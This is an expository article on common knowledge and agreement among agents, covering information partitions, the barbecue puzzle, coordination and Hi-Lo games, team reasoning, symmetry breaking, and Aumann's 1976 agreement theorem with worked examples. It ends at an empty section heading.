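# Common knowledge and agreement among agents with identical information

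## What it means for agents to know the same things

The study of common knowledge and agreement is about whether agents who start from the same beliefs and know the same things must agree, whether they can settle on one plan, and whether they will avoid conflict. An agent is anything that holds beliefs and makes choices, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. Philosophers and economists took up these questions in the 1960s, and computer scientists joined them in the 1980s. The answers depend a good deal on exactly what the agents have in common.

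Suppose two adjusters at an insurance company have the same claim file, and each must decide whether to pay or refuse the claim without speaking to the other. Two copies of one program that have both read the file would be in the same position. Having the same evidence doesn't guarantee that the adjusters will decide alike, because they may differ on everything else that goes into the decision.

Before either of them opened the file, they may have had different *priors*, the probabilities an agent has before taking in its information. For example, they may have disagreed about how common fraud is. They may also want different things, if one cares about the company's money and the other about getting honest claimants paid quickly. And they may use different decision rules. Given the same probabilities and aims, one may pick the option with the best average result, while the other picks the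 option whose worst result is least bad. Evidence, priors, aims and decision rules are therefore four separate things to have in common, and they are easy to confuse.

Bonanno (2015) begins a game theory textbook with a case in which a player's best choice depends on her aims. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, Sarah and Steven each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, both get nothing. Stealing never brings Sarah less money than splitting, but Bonanno objects that concluding she should steal assumes she is selfish and greedy. If she likes an even division best, and would rather Steven had the money than nobody, then splitting is better for her whatever Steven does, even though the rules and prizes are the same. Agents have the same aims when they rank the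 outcomes alike, and a shared temperament does not guarantee this. Two greedy players, for example, rank the outcomes differently because each most wants to take the $100,000 and leave the other with nothing.

The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) uses an assumption similar to a shared rule of decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Lewis assumed that agents know they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information". Each agent therefore knows that the others can conclude whatever she can from a public fact. The agents draw conclusions in the same way, but may act on them differently. They must also know that they are alike, which is a stronger requirement than being alike.

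### States, evidence and probabilities

Economists describe evidence with set theory. A *state* is a full description of how things might be, and an *event* is a set of states. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) uses six states, which we can picture as the faces of a die rolled under a cup. The event "2 or 3" contains two states. An agent's evidence sorts the states into groups, which form the agent's *information partition*. The agent can tell which group the true state is in, but cannot tell apart the states inside that group. The agent knows an event when every state in that group belongs to the event.

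Say that Ana's partition is {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6} and Ben's is {1,2}, {3,4}, {5}, {6}. Both of them begin by giving each face a probability of one sixth. Because they start from the same distribution, they have a *common prior*. Each then learns which group the roll fell in and moves to a *posterior*, the probability after taking in the information. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of an event $A$ for an agent whose group is $I$:

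$$P(A \mid I) = \frac{P(A \cap I)}{P(I)}$$

The agent discards every state outside its group and finds the share of the remaining probability that belongs to the event. If the die shows 3, Ana's group is {1,2,3}, so she gives "2 or 3" a probability of (2/6)/(3/6), or 2/3. Ben's group is {3,4}, so he gives it (1/6)/(2/6), or 1/2.

| Roll | Ana's group | Ana's posterior for "2 or 3" | Ben's group | Ben's posterior for "2 or 3" |
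|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 3, 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 0 | 3, 4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Ana and Ben differ on four of the six rolls, and since they share a prior, the whole difference comes from their evidence. If they showed each other that evidence after a roll of 3, the only roll in both their groups would be 3. Each would then give "2 or 3" a probability of 1, higher than either gave it before.

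Bayes' rule takes only two inputs, the prior and the group of states the agent can't rule out. Two agents who share both therefore have the same posterior, with no need for discussion or a theorem. Sharing only one doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two adjusters read the same file, and its contents are nine times as likely if the claim is fraudulent as if it isn't. An adjuster who started at a 1% chance of fraud ends at about 8%, while one who started at 10% ends at 50%.

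The theorems about agreement matter for agents who have different evidence but know something about one another's opinions. Robert Aumann proved the best known of these theorems in 1976. It shows that agents with a common prior cannot hold different posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge, which means that every agent knows them, every agent knows that every agent knows them, and so on without end.

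### What a public announcement adds

A fact is *mutual knowledge* when everyone knows it. It is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The usual illustration is an old puzzle that J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells as a story about a barbecue.

Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have been eating spareribs. Cathy and Jennifer have sauce on their faces and Mark does not. Each can see the other two faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone with sauce on their face has wiped it off. All three reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same. At the first ring, nobody moves. At the second, Cathy and Jennifer reach for a napkin.

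Cathy reasons, "If my face were clean, Jennifer would have seen two clean faces. She would have known from the cook's words that she was the messy one, and she would have wiped her face at the first ring. She didn't, so my face is messy." Jennifer reasons the same way about Cathy.

The cook told the diners nothing they hadn't already seen. Cathy could see Jennifer's messy face, Jennifer could see Cathy's, and Mark could see both. But before the announcement, Cathy didn't know whether her own face was clean. If it was, Jennifer saw two clean faces and couldn't rule out that everyone was clean. So Cathy knew that someone was messy, but didn't know that Jennifer knew it. After the announcement she did know, so when Jennifer stayed still at the first ring, Cathy could infer that her own face was messy. Without the announcement, none of them could have worked out the state of their own face, however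 many times the bell rang. Whispering the same sentence to each diner in secret wouldn't have helped either, because each would have heard a fact they already knew and learned nothing about the others.

With more messy faces, the first gap in what the diners know about each other's knowledge comes at a higher level. In Bonanno's version, three students all wear red hats, each sees only the other two, and a professor announces that the hats are not all white. Everyone already knew this, and everyone knew that everyone knew it, but the first student did not know that the second knew that the third knew. Before the announcement, the professor could have asked the students in turn, any number of times, whether they knew the colour of their own hats, and they would always have answered "no". After it, two answers of "no" are enough for the third student to work out that her hat is red. In general,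 if *k* diners are messy, all *k* reach for their napkins at ring *k*.

### Common knowledge as a partition

Partitions remove the need to check an endless list of conditions one by one. Liang pictures Ana's partition laid above Ben's, with an ant on the true state. The ant can walk anywhere inside a group and cross between the two partitions at any state. The states it can get to are *reachable* from its starting state. An ant that starts on 1 can walk to 3 inside Ana's group {1,2,3}, cross over, walk to 4 inside Ben's group {3,4}, cross back, and walk to 5 inside Ana's group {4,5}, but it can't get to 6.

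Reachability thus sorts the states into a new partition, {1,2,3,4,5} and {6}. This partition, called the *meet*, is the finest one that is coarser than both Ana's and Ben's. An event is common knowledge at a state exactly when it contains every state in the same group of the meet. This is because each walk across a group adds a link to a chain of the form "Ana thinks it possible that Ben thinks it possible that...". If the ant can reach a state where the event is false, some chain of that form ends with "the event is false", so the event is not common knowledge.

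Working through the levels by hand gives the same answer. Ana and Ben both know the event "the roll is at least 3" when the roll is 4, 5 or 6. They both know that they both know it only at 5 and 6, because at 4 Ben thinks 3 is possible, and at 3 Ana would think 1 is possible. The next level removes 5, because at 5 Ana thinks 4 is possible. Only 6 is left, and it remains at every further level. So when the die shows 5, both know that the roll is at least 3 and each knows that the other knows it, but it is not common knowledge.

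There are eight possible states, one for each combination of clean and messy faces among the three diners. Each diner sees the other two faces but not their own, so they can't distinguish two states that differ only in their own face. Before the cook speaks, chains of such indistinguishable states connect all eight, so only what is true in all of them is common knowledge. The cook's announcement that at least one diner is messy rules out the state in which all three faces are clean. The other seven stay connected, and the announced fact is now common knowledge in all of them.

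If two agents have exactly the same partition, the meet is that same partition, and whatever one of them knows is common knowledge between them. This settles the matter for the adjusters with one file only if the states also describe what each adjuster knows about the other. In an example from Liang, the file contains either a 1 or a 2, and the second agent either has read it or has not, which makes four states. The first agent has read the file but cannot tell whether the second has. When the second has read it, both know what it contains, but the first does not know that the second knows. Agents who hold the same file can therefore still have different information about their whole situation. It is also disputed whether anyone outside a model ever has full common knowledge.

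The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge in a 1967 technical report, published in 1969. Also in 1969, Lewis introduced the term and gave the first full philosophical account. Stephen Schiffer in 1972 and Aumann in 1976 gave their own definitions, and Aumann's paper brought the partition version into economics.

### Games, and one prior for all the players

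To ask whether agents can settle on a plan, we also need to describe how their choices interact. A *game* consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a *payoff* for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only their own. If the two adjusters cared only about giving the same answer, "both pay" and "both refuse" would each be a Nash equilibrium.

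Common knowledge matters here because a joint plan can only depend on things both sides can recognise. Bonanno shows this with a wager. Abby will secretly pick 2, 4 or 6, then write the number just below it on one slip and the number just above it on another. She will hand one slip to Bruno and the other to Caroline, who sit in separate rooms. Bruno and Caroline will each write down a pair of numbers. If the pairs match and include Bruno's number, Abby pays each of them $1,000. Otherwise each pays her $1,000. Bruno and Caroline may agree on a plan the day before.

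Bruno and Caroline can win every time by writing (1,5) if Bruno has a 1 or a 5, and (3,7) if he has a 3 or a 7. Caroline can always tell which case they are in, because Bruno must have a 1 or a 5 when she holds a 3 or a 7, and a 3 or a 7 when she holds a 1 or a 5. Which case occurs is therefore common knowledge between them, even though they never have the same evidence in this game. The more obvious plan, writing (1,3) if Bruno gets a low number and (5,7) if he gets a high one, fails when Caroline holds a 5, because Bruno might then have a 3 or a 7.

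Everybody in Abby's wager knows the rules and the stakes, but real competitors often don't. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price when neither knows the other's costs. The price the first firm should charge depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first's costs, on what it thinks the second firm thinks the first believes, and so on. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

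Harsanyi replaced the hierarchy of beliefs with a single lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a "type" for each firm, which fixes its costs, its resources and how much it knows about its rival. Both firms know the probabilities that govern the draw, but each sees only its own type. Each firm's beliefs about the other then follow from this distribution by Bayes' rule. Harsanyi called beliefs *consistent* when one "basic probability distribution" can generate them all in this way. This distribution is a common prior, so any difference between the firms' probabilities comes from a difference in what they have seen.

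Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968) recommends a consistent model unless there are special reasons against one, and extends the theory to cases where no basic distribution exists. The stronger view that economists came to call the Harsanyi doctrine holds that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Critics have disputed it since. If one of the two adjusters began at a 1% chance of fraud and the other at 10%, the doctrine implies that they had different evidence before either of them opened the file. Perhaps one had spent years doing work where false claims were common.

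## Choosing one plan with the same knowledge and the same aims (from 1960)

Suppose the two adjusters have the same prior and the same file, and each wants only for their answers to match. They have no preference between paying and refusing, and neither can tell from the file which answer the other will give. They are in a *coordination game*, in which each agent does best if the agents' choices fit together, and the choices can fit together in more than one way.

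The economist Thomas Schelling discussed such games in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed where to meet. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. But Schelling thought the couple had a good chance of finding each other, since each would look for a place so obvious that both would be sure it was obvious to both.

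The Encyclopedia turns the story into a game in which Liz and Robert search a store with four floors and meet if they pick the same one. Each of the four ways of meeting is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who changed floors alone would miss the other. Robert should go to the second floor, for example, only if he is confident enough that Liz will, and she will go only if she is confident enough that he will. He therefore needs to form an expectation about what she expects him to do, then about what she expects him to expect her to do, and so on. Thinking harder doesn't help him choose, because he could go through the same steps for the third floor.

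### Precedent and salience

Schelling's couple escape the regress with a *focal point*, an option that each agent expects the others to choose because it stands out. In the Encyclopedia's version, both spouses love cappuccino and each knows that the other does, so they both go to the coffee bar.

In *Convention*, Lewis used the same idea to explain how people settle on one solution to a recurring problem. People follow a convention because they expect the others to follow it, and they would have followed a different one if they had expected that instead. He thought that these expectations could come from explicit agreement, from salience (one option standing out) or from precedent, which is itself a source of salience. If Liz and Robert found each other at the coffee bar last month, the coffee bar stands out today, even if they dislike the coffee. Lewis's main application was language, where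 speakers need to use words in the same way but could have matched words to things in many other ways.

Lewis also explained how one past meeting could support an endless series of expectations. Because both spouses were there, each has reason to believe that the meeting took place and that the other has reason to believe this too. The meeting also gives each of them reason to expect the other at the coffee bar. If they know that they draw conclusions in the same way, Robert can infer that Liz expects him there, that she can infer the same about him, and so on indefinitely. Lewis wrote of *reasons* to believe, which the spouses may never turn into actual beliefs, so neither has to think infinitely many thoughts. He later regretted the term "common knowledge", since an expectation that arises in this way could be false.

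All of this depends on the spouses reading the precedent in the same way. Suppose that last month they met at the coffee bar, on the floor where they had been shopping, and today they lose each other while shopping on another floor. Liz may think, "We meet at the coffee bar", and Robert, "We meet on the floor where we were shopping". Both rules fit their past experience. They have the same evidence and the same aim, but they will miss each other because they generalise differently, which is why Lewis had to assume shared inductive standards. Even a perfectly rational Robert has no reason to go to the place that stands out unless he thinks that Liz will go there, and he can't work that out from her being rational because it depends on her habits of thought.

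### When one outcome is best for everyone

The game of Hi-Lo removes one possible source of the difficulty, which is that the floors are equally good. Two players each choose A or B without communicating. If both choose A they get 2 each, if both choose B they get 1 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Nearly everyone thinks it obvious that they should both choose A.

Standard game theory does not deliver this result. It uses best-reply reasoning, in which a player works out her best choice given what she expects the other to do. If she gives probability $q$ to the other choosing A, then A is worth $2q$ to her on average and B is worth $1-q$, so she should choose A if $q$ is greater than 1/3. She knows that the other player is rational and is reasoning about her in the same way, but this does not determine $q$. If both expect A, both are right to choose A, and if both expect B, both are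 right to choose B. Karpus and Gold, who use these payoffs in *Team Reasoning*, point out a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Each then gets only 2/3 on average, which is less than the 1 each would get if both chose B.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that the players' rationality and their common knowledge of it do not imply that they should choose A, the better option. They imply only that each player should choose A if the other will. Gold and Sugden admit that many people find this conclusion incredible. When experimenters give the two options neutral labels, the overwhelming majority of people choose the better one.

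One proposal is that a player with no idea what the other will do should treat the other's two choices as equally likely. A is then worth 1 and B is worth 1/2, so she chooses A. This leads both players to the right choice, but through a false belief, because if rational players reason this way, each can work out that the other will certainly choose A. Gold and Sugden accept that theories of imperfect rationality can explain the choice of A, but find it unsatisfactory to need one for such a simple game.

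### "What should we do?"

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed an alternative called *team reasoning*, in which a player looks for the combination of choices that would be best for the team and then does her part in it. In Gold and Sugden's basic version, she starts from common knowledge of three things: that each member thinks of the group as a unit that acts together, that each wants the group to do as well as possible by the same measure, and that one combination of choices is best by that measure. She concludes that she should do her part. In Hi-Lo the best combination is A and A, so she chooses A. Her conclusion is not conditional on the other player choosing A, so the regress does not arise.

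Critics have objected that team reasoning changes game theory's question from "What should I do?" to "What should we do?" Some suspect that it is ordinary individual reasoning by people with unusually generous preferences, and others that it isn't reasoning at all.

Gold and Sugden show that generous preferences would not guarantee cooperation. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Mutual cooperation gives each player 8 and mutual defection gives each 6. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Now suppose that both players want only to maximize the average payoff, which is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they do different things. The players now have the same aim, but the new game has the same structure as Hi-Lo.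 A player who expects the other to defect should still defect, because an average of 6 is better than 5.

They agree with critics that the question has changed. In their view, people who reason about how to reach a goal must already have some idea of who is acting, and "I" is no more rational an answer than "we". A player can't think of herself as a separate agent and as part of a larger one in the same piece of reasoning, so "I should defect" and "we should not both defect" don't contradict each other, because they start from different premises.

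This is a good defence of team reasoning as a way to think. But it also means that the players need something more than shared knowledge, shared aims and rationality, because both of them have to ask the "we" question. Bacharach thought that whether people do so depends on how they happen to see the situation, much as a well-known drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. He allowed for a player who sees a problem for "us" but is unsure whether the other does. In the game with averages of 8, 6 and 5, suppose that each player has probability $w$ of seeing it as a problem for "us", and that anyone who does not will defect. If players who see it as a problem for "us" cooperate, the average payoff is

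$$8w^2 + 10w(1-w) + 6(1-w)^2 = 6 - 2w + 4w^2$$

This is higher than the 6 they would get from universal defection only if $w$ is more than 1/2. In Sugden's stricter version, a team reasoner does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others also reason as a team and will act on it. Gold and Sugden compare her to a country that ratifies a treaty which comes into force only when enough others have ratified it. Her assurance might come from a public commitment or from long experience of other people's behaviour, so even a team reasoner needs something like a precedent.

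### Would perfect utilitarians tell the truth?

According to Gold and Sugden, the philosopher David Hodgson was the first person to use Hi-Lo, in a 1967 argument about utilitarian ethics. An *act-utilitarian* holds that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences for everyone. Act-utilitarians who agree about what counts as a good consequence have the same aim. Hodgson imagined a society of them, all highly rational and well informed, and argued that they would have no reason to keep promises or tell the truth.

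MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out Hodgson's argument. Promises and truthful statements are useful mainly because people rely on them, which they do only if they expect others to keep their word and tell the truth. But perfect act-utilitarians keep a promise only when keeping it has the best consequences. Suppose Liz promises to meet Robert at noon. If he doesn't expect her to come, he won't be there, and she will do more good elsewhere. So she has a reason to go only if he expects her, and he has a reason to expect her only if he thinks she has a reason to go. Hodgson concluded that neither ever gets such a reason. His utilitarians would lose the benefits of promising and of communication, and so would produce worse results than people who simply kept their word. As the handout notes, this would not obviously make act-utilitarianism false, since it might be true and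 still be a bad theory for people to live by.

Lewis's reply, "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972), considers two utilitarians who each press one of two buttons and do good only if the buttons match. One tells the other which button he has pressed. If Hodgson was right, the listener should ignore what the speaker says, because she has a reason to believe him only if he has a reason to be truthful, and he has one only if she will believe him. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis objects that Hodgson tacitly gives his utilitarians no premises except those he states in describing the case. Knowledgeable people would know more. The listener might know, for example, that the speaker has always told the truth when it was useful for her to know it.

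Adrian Piper defends Hodgson in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She argues that the expectations Lewis relies on assume that people in this society can already keep agreements and tell the truth, which Hodgson had questioned. She also argues that Lewis cannot settle the matter with single examples, because a particular truthful statement presupposes general conventions about how people use words. Finally, she sees a problem with the suggestion that people who became perfect utilitarians could keep using their old rules of thumb.

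Hodgson was right that nobody can derive truthfulness from rationality and good will alone. A society in which everyone tells the truth and is believed fits the act-utilitarian principle, but so does one in which nobody believes anything and speaking is pointless. His argument fails when he infers that people have no reason to be truthful because their principle gives them none. Well-informed people also know how others have behaved. If Liz has kept her promises until now, and Robert has no sign that she is about to stop, he should expect her at noon, and then she does the most good by going. This doesn't assume what Lewis needed to prove, since Robert's evidence is about what Liz has done, not what act-utilitarianism requires. Piper's objection has more force against a society with no past, whose members would have no precedent to use and no common language in which to propose one.

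In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Donald Regan (1980) imagined that Whiff and Poof are the only two agents in the moral universe, and that each has a button. The state of the world is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If both push, each has done the best he could given what the other did. The same is true if neither pushes, although the result is worse. Regan called act-utilitarianism "indeterminate" because everyone can satisfy it in more than one way, with results of different value.

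J. L. Mackie had responded to such cases by saying that rational and well-meaning people who understood the situation would go for the best result as if they had planned it together. Regan agreed that it was obvious what Whiff and Poof should do, but denied that the act-utilitarian principle made it obvious. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, the principle requires Whiff not to push either. Under Regan's own theory, each agent should find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do his part in the best plan for that group. Gold and Sugden count this theory as an early form of team reasoning.

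### Tasks that need different actions

Another argument for pushing is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever is right for one must be right for the other. They should therefore do the same thing, and the best thing for both to do is push. Regan answered with a second game in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. Under the symmetry argument, both push and get 3. Getting 4 requires *symmetry breaking*, which means getting two agents in identical positions to do different things.

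The problem is easiest to see in a room with two doors. Two identical agents must leave by different doors, and they can't communicate. If both follow the same fixed rule and have the same evidence, they take the same door and fail every time. They can do better if each acts at random. If each takes the first door with probability $p$, independently of the other, they succeed when one takes the first door and the other takes the second. This can happen in two ways, so the chance of success is

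$$2p(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The squared term can only reduce the total, so the agents do best by setting $p$ to 1/2, which succeeds half the time. With three agents and three doors, the best chance of success falls to 6/27, or 2/9.

| Game | Both take the first option | Both take the second | One takes each | Best average for identical agents | Best result with assigned roles |
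|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Whiff and Poof | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Regan's second game | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Two doors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The column for identical agents assumes that both randomise separately with the same probability. In Regan's second game the average is $3p^2 + 8p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that each agent pushes. It is highest at $p = 4/5$, where it is 3.2. So even in that game, tossing a coin with the right bias is better than following the argument from symmetry, but worse than assigning just one agent to push. Team reasoning alone can't tell the agents which of them should push, because Gold and Sugden's basic version gives an answer only when a single combination of choices is best. Here two are equally good, one where only Whiff pushes and one where only Poof does.

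The two-door problem is much easier if the agents can see when they have failed and try again. Each tosses a private coin to choose a door, and if they reach for the same one they toss again. Every round fails with probability 1/2, so the chance that they are still failing after $k$ rounds is $1/2^k$, which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds. On average they need two rounds. They have to see their failures to know when to stop. Even agents with no past can create a precedent this way, because a success gives them different histories, and each can take the door that worked before if the task comes up again.

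A public coin, which both agents see, doesn't help them choose different doors. If it lands heads, both see heads, apply the same rule and reach for the same door. Liz and Robert have the opposite problem, since they need to choose the same floor. If they choose among four equally good floors with private dice, they meet only a quarter of the time, but with a public four-sided die they would meet every time. For the same reason, two exact copies of a program with no random element, given exactly the same input, will always pick the same floor and never leave by different doors.

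The public coin is useful only if something distinguishes the agents. They could then follow the rule "on heads, agent 1 takes the first door; on tails, agent 2 does". But they could also do without the coin and always give agent 1 the first door, so the coin only adds a fair way to decide who gets which door.

Suppose each agent reads a notice that says "Agent 1 takes the first door and agent 2 takes the second", and it is common knowledge that both have read it. They still can't act on it, because neither knows whether it is agent 1 or agent 2. A complete description of the room would list both agents and what each knows, but an agent who matched both entries equally well couldn't tell which one was about it. To use the notice, one agent has to know "I am agent 1" and the other has to know "I am agent 2", so they no longer have identical information. Different serial numbers would be enough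 to tell them apart, and so would standing in different places, if each agent takes the nearest door.

People often rely on such differences without noticing. Lewis described a town where the telephone exchange cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, nobody called. The convention was that the original caller would call back. It worked because one person knew they had made the call and the other knew they had received it.

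In the 1980s, Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied how computer programs could cooperate without communicating. They proposed judging the rationality of whole decision procedures, not only of single actions. If two programs are certain to run the same procedure, whoever picks it can compare the results of both using each option. In Hi-Lo, "choose A" gives each program 2 and "choose B" gives each 1, so "choose A" is the better procedure, and there is no regress of expectations. With the two doors, the best procedure that doesn't use a difference between the programs is to toss a fair coin, which still fails half the time.

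## The agreement theorem of 1976

Most agents have different evidence, and they often hear each other's conclusions without the reasons behind them. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the agents have different evidence.

Aumann's theorem concerns a finite set of states, a partition for Ana, a partition for Ben, and a common prior $P$ that gives every group in either partition a positive probability. If, at the true state, it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior for an event $A$ is $x$ and Ben's is $y$, then $x = y$. Aumann published this with some diffidence, because he thought it mathematically trivial once the right framework was in place.

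### The proof

If 40% of the pupils in every class at a school wear glasses, then 40% of the whole school wears glasses. If all the pupils go home by bus, and the share who wear glasses is the same on every bus, that share must also be 40%, because the buses together carry the same pupils as the classes.

In the proof, the classes correspond to Ana's groups of states and the buses to Ben's. The school corresponds to $M$, the group of the meet that contains the true state. An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in $M$. So if it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior is $x$, her posterior is $x$ at every state in $M$.

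Because the meet is coarser than Ana's partition, $M$ consists of whole groups from her partition, $G_1, \dots, G_m$, which do not overlap. In each of them her posterior is $x$, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(A \cap G_j) = x \, P(G_j)$$

Adding up these equations for all of Ana's groups in $M$ gives

$$P(A \cap M) = x \, P(M)$$

So $x$ is the probability of $A$ given $M$. Ben's groups also make up exactly $M$, so by the same addition $y$ is the probability of $A$ given $M$. Since Ana and Ben have the same $P$ and $M$, $x$ and $y$ are equal.

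In the earlier die example, the rolls from 1 to 5 form one group of the meet. Ana's posterior for "2 or 3" is 2/3 on some of these rolls and 0 on others, so it isn't common knowledge and the theorem does not apply. The two agents' posteriors are common knowledge only when the die shows 6, and then both are 0.

The shared prior limits how Ana and Ben can disagree even on the lower rolls. Over the rolls from 1 to 5, each of their posteriors averages 2/5, the probability of "2 or 3" among those five rolls. If it were common knowledge that Ana's posterior was higher than Ben's, it would be higher for every one of those rolls, and the averages couldn't be equal.

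The same reasoning applies to bets. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) surveys results implying that two people who care only about their average winnings cannot have common knowledge that both expect to profit from a bet. Suppose the die shows 3, and Ana offers Ben 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the roll is 2 or 3. She gives that event a probability of 2/3, so she expects to gain. Ben gives it 1/2, so at first he expects to gain too. But Ana would make this offer only if her group were {1,2,3}. Ben knows that the roll is 3 or 4, so he can infer that it is 3 and should refuse to sell.

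### Knowing each other's opinions

Two people's posteriors can differ even when each knows the other's. Aumann showed this with four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Ana's partition is {*a*,*b*}, {*c*,*d*} and Ben's is {*a*,*b*,*c*}, {*d*}. The event is {*a*,*d*}, and the true state is *a*.

| State | Ana's group | Ana's posterior for {*a*,*d*} | Ben's group | Ben's posterior for {*a*,*d*} |
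|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a*, *b* | 1/2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 1/3 |
| *b* | *a*, *b* | 1/2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 1/3 |
| *c* | *c*, *d* | 1/2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | 1/3 |
| *d* | *c*, *d* | 1/2 | *d* | 1 |

Ana's posterior is 1/2 in every state, so Ben knows what it is. Ben's posterior is 1/3 in both states Ana thinks possible, so she knows his as well. Their posteriors therefore differ even though each knows the other's.

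Ben's posterior is not common knowledge, because Ben thinks the state may be *c*. If it were, Ana would think the state might be *d*, where Ben would be certain of the event. So Ben doesn't know that Ana knows his posterior. The meet has one group, containing all four states. Ben's average posterior over that group is (3/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(1) = 1/2, which must equal Ana's posterior when they share a prior, and does.

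### Two observers of one coin

Aumann's other example is a coin whose bias nobody knows. Ana and Ben begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Under that prior, someone who has seen $h$ heads in $n$ tosses gives heads on the next toss a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Ana sees one toss land heads, so her posterior for heads on the next toss is 2/3. Ben sees a different toss land tails, so his is 1/3. If they tell each other these numbers, each can infer what the other saw. Both then have one head and one tail as evidence, so both move to 1/2.

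The case is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other saw. Suppose Ana saw three heads and a tail, which gives her 2/3, and Ben saw two heads and two tails, which gives him 1/2. When Ben hears "2/3", he can't tell whether it comes from a single head or from a longer series of tosses, so he doesn't know how much weight to give it. Aumann's theorem implies that they will end up with equal posteriors if they keep exchanging revised numbers until those numbers are common knowledge, though he granted that this isn't obvious.

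This case requires a prior for the number of tosses. Suppose Ana and Ben each got either one toss or four, decided by separate fair draws. When Ana hears "1/2", she can infer that Ben saw two heads in four tosses, since no other result would give him that number. Together they have seen five heads in eight tosses, so she moves to 6/10, or 3/5.

Ben has two possibilities to weigh. Given his own tosses, the chance that Ana had one toss and saw a head is 1/4, and the chance that she had four and saw exactly three heads is 5/42. He therefore gives a probability of 21/31 to the single toss. The combined evidence would justify 4/7 if she had one toss and 3/5 if she had four, so his new posterior is

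$$\frac{21}{31}\cdot\frac{4}{7} + \frac{10}{31}\cdot\frac{3}{5} = \frac{18}{31}$$

This is about 0.58, so they still disagree slightly. But when Ana announces 3/5, Ben learns that she had four tosses, because with one toss she would have announced 4/7. He then changes his estimate to 3/5 too.

### What the theorem leaves open

In both coin examples, Ana and Ben end up knowing all of each other's relevant evidence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Suppose Ana sees one fair coin, Ben sees another, and the event is that the two coins match. Each person's posterior is 1/2 whatever they see. The posteriors are equal and common knowledge, but neither person knows what the other saw. If they showed each other their coins, both posteriors would become 0 or 1. The posterior people agree on can therefore be much less informative than the one they would reach by pooling their evidence.

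The probability that two people agree on can also be further from the truth than the one they started with. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who give a false hypothesis a probability of 75%. They run different experiments and tell each other their updated probabilities until they agree on 78%.

The theorem also does not rule out common knowledge of disagreement. If Ben has looked at a tossed coin and Ana has watched him look, it is common knowledge that Ana gives heads a probability of 1/2 and that Ben gives it some other probability. It isn't common knowledge whether his is 0 or 1, so the theorem does not apply.

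Researchers have long disputed whether different people really start from the same prior. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, also identifies assumptions that Aumann used in his proof but left out of his statement of the theorem. The proof uses classical probability theory, and Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, point out that one cannot assume the theorem holds for agents who observe quantum phenomena.

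Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions often assign very different probabilities to the same event. He noted that one might treat this as evidence against the Harsanyi doctrine, which attributes all such differences to information, but he did not find it conclusive. People can respect each other's judgement and still suspect each other of errors in working out their posteriors, such as the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described in 1974. Tversky had also suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think.

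On this explanation, people could share a prior and still disagree openly. If Ana suspects that Ben ignores bad news, she has a reason to discount the probability he announces, because it may not be the one his evidence supports.

### From opinions to actions

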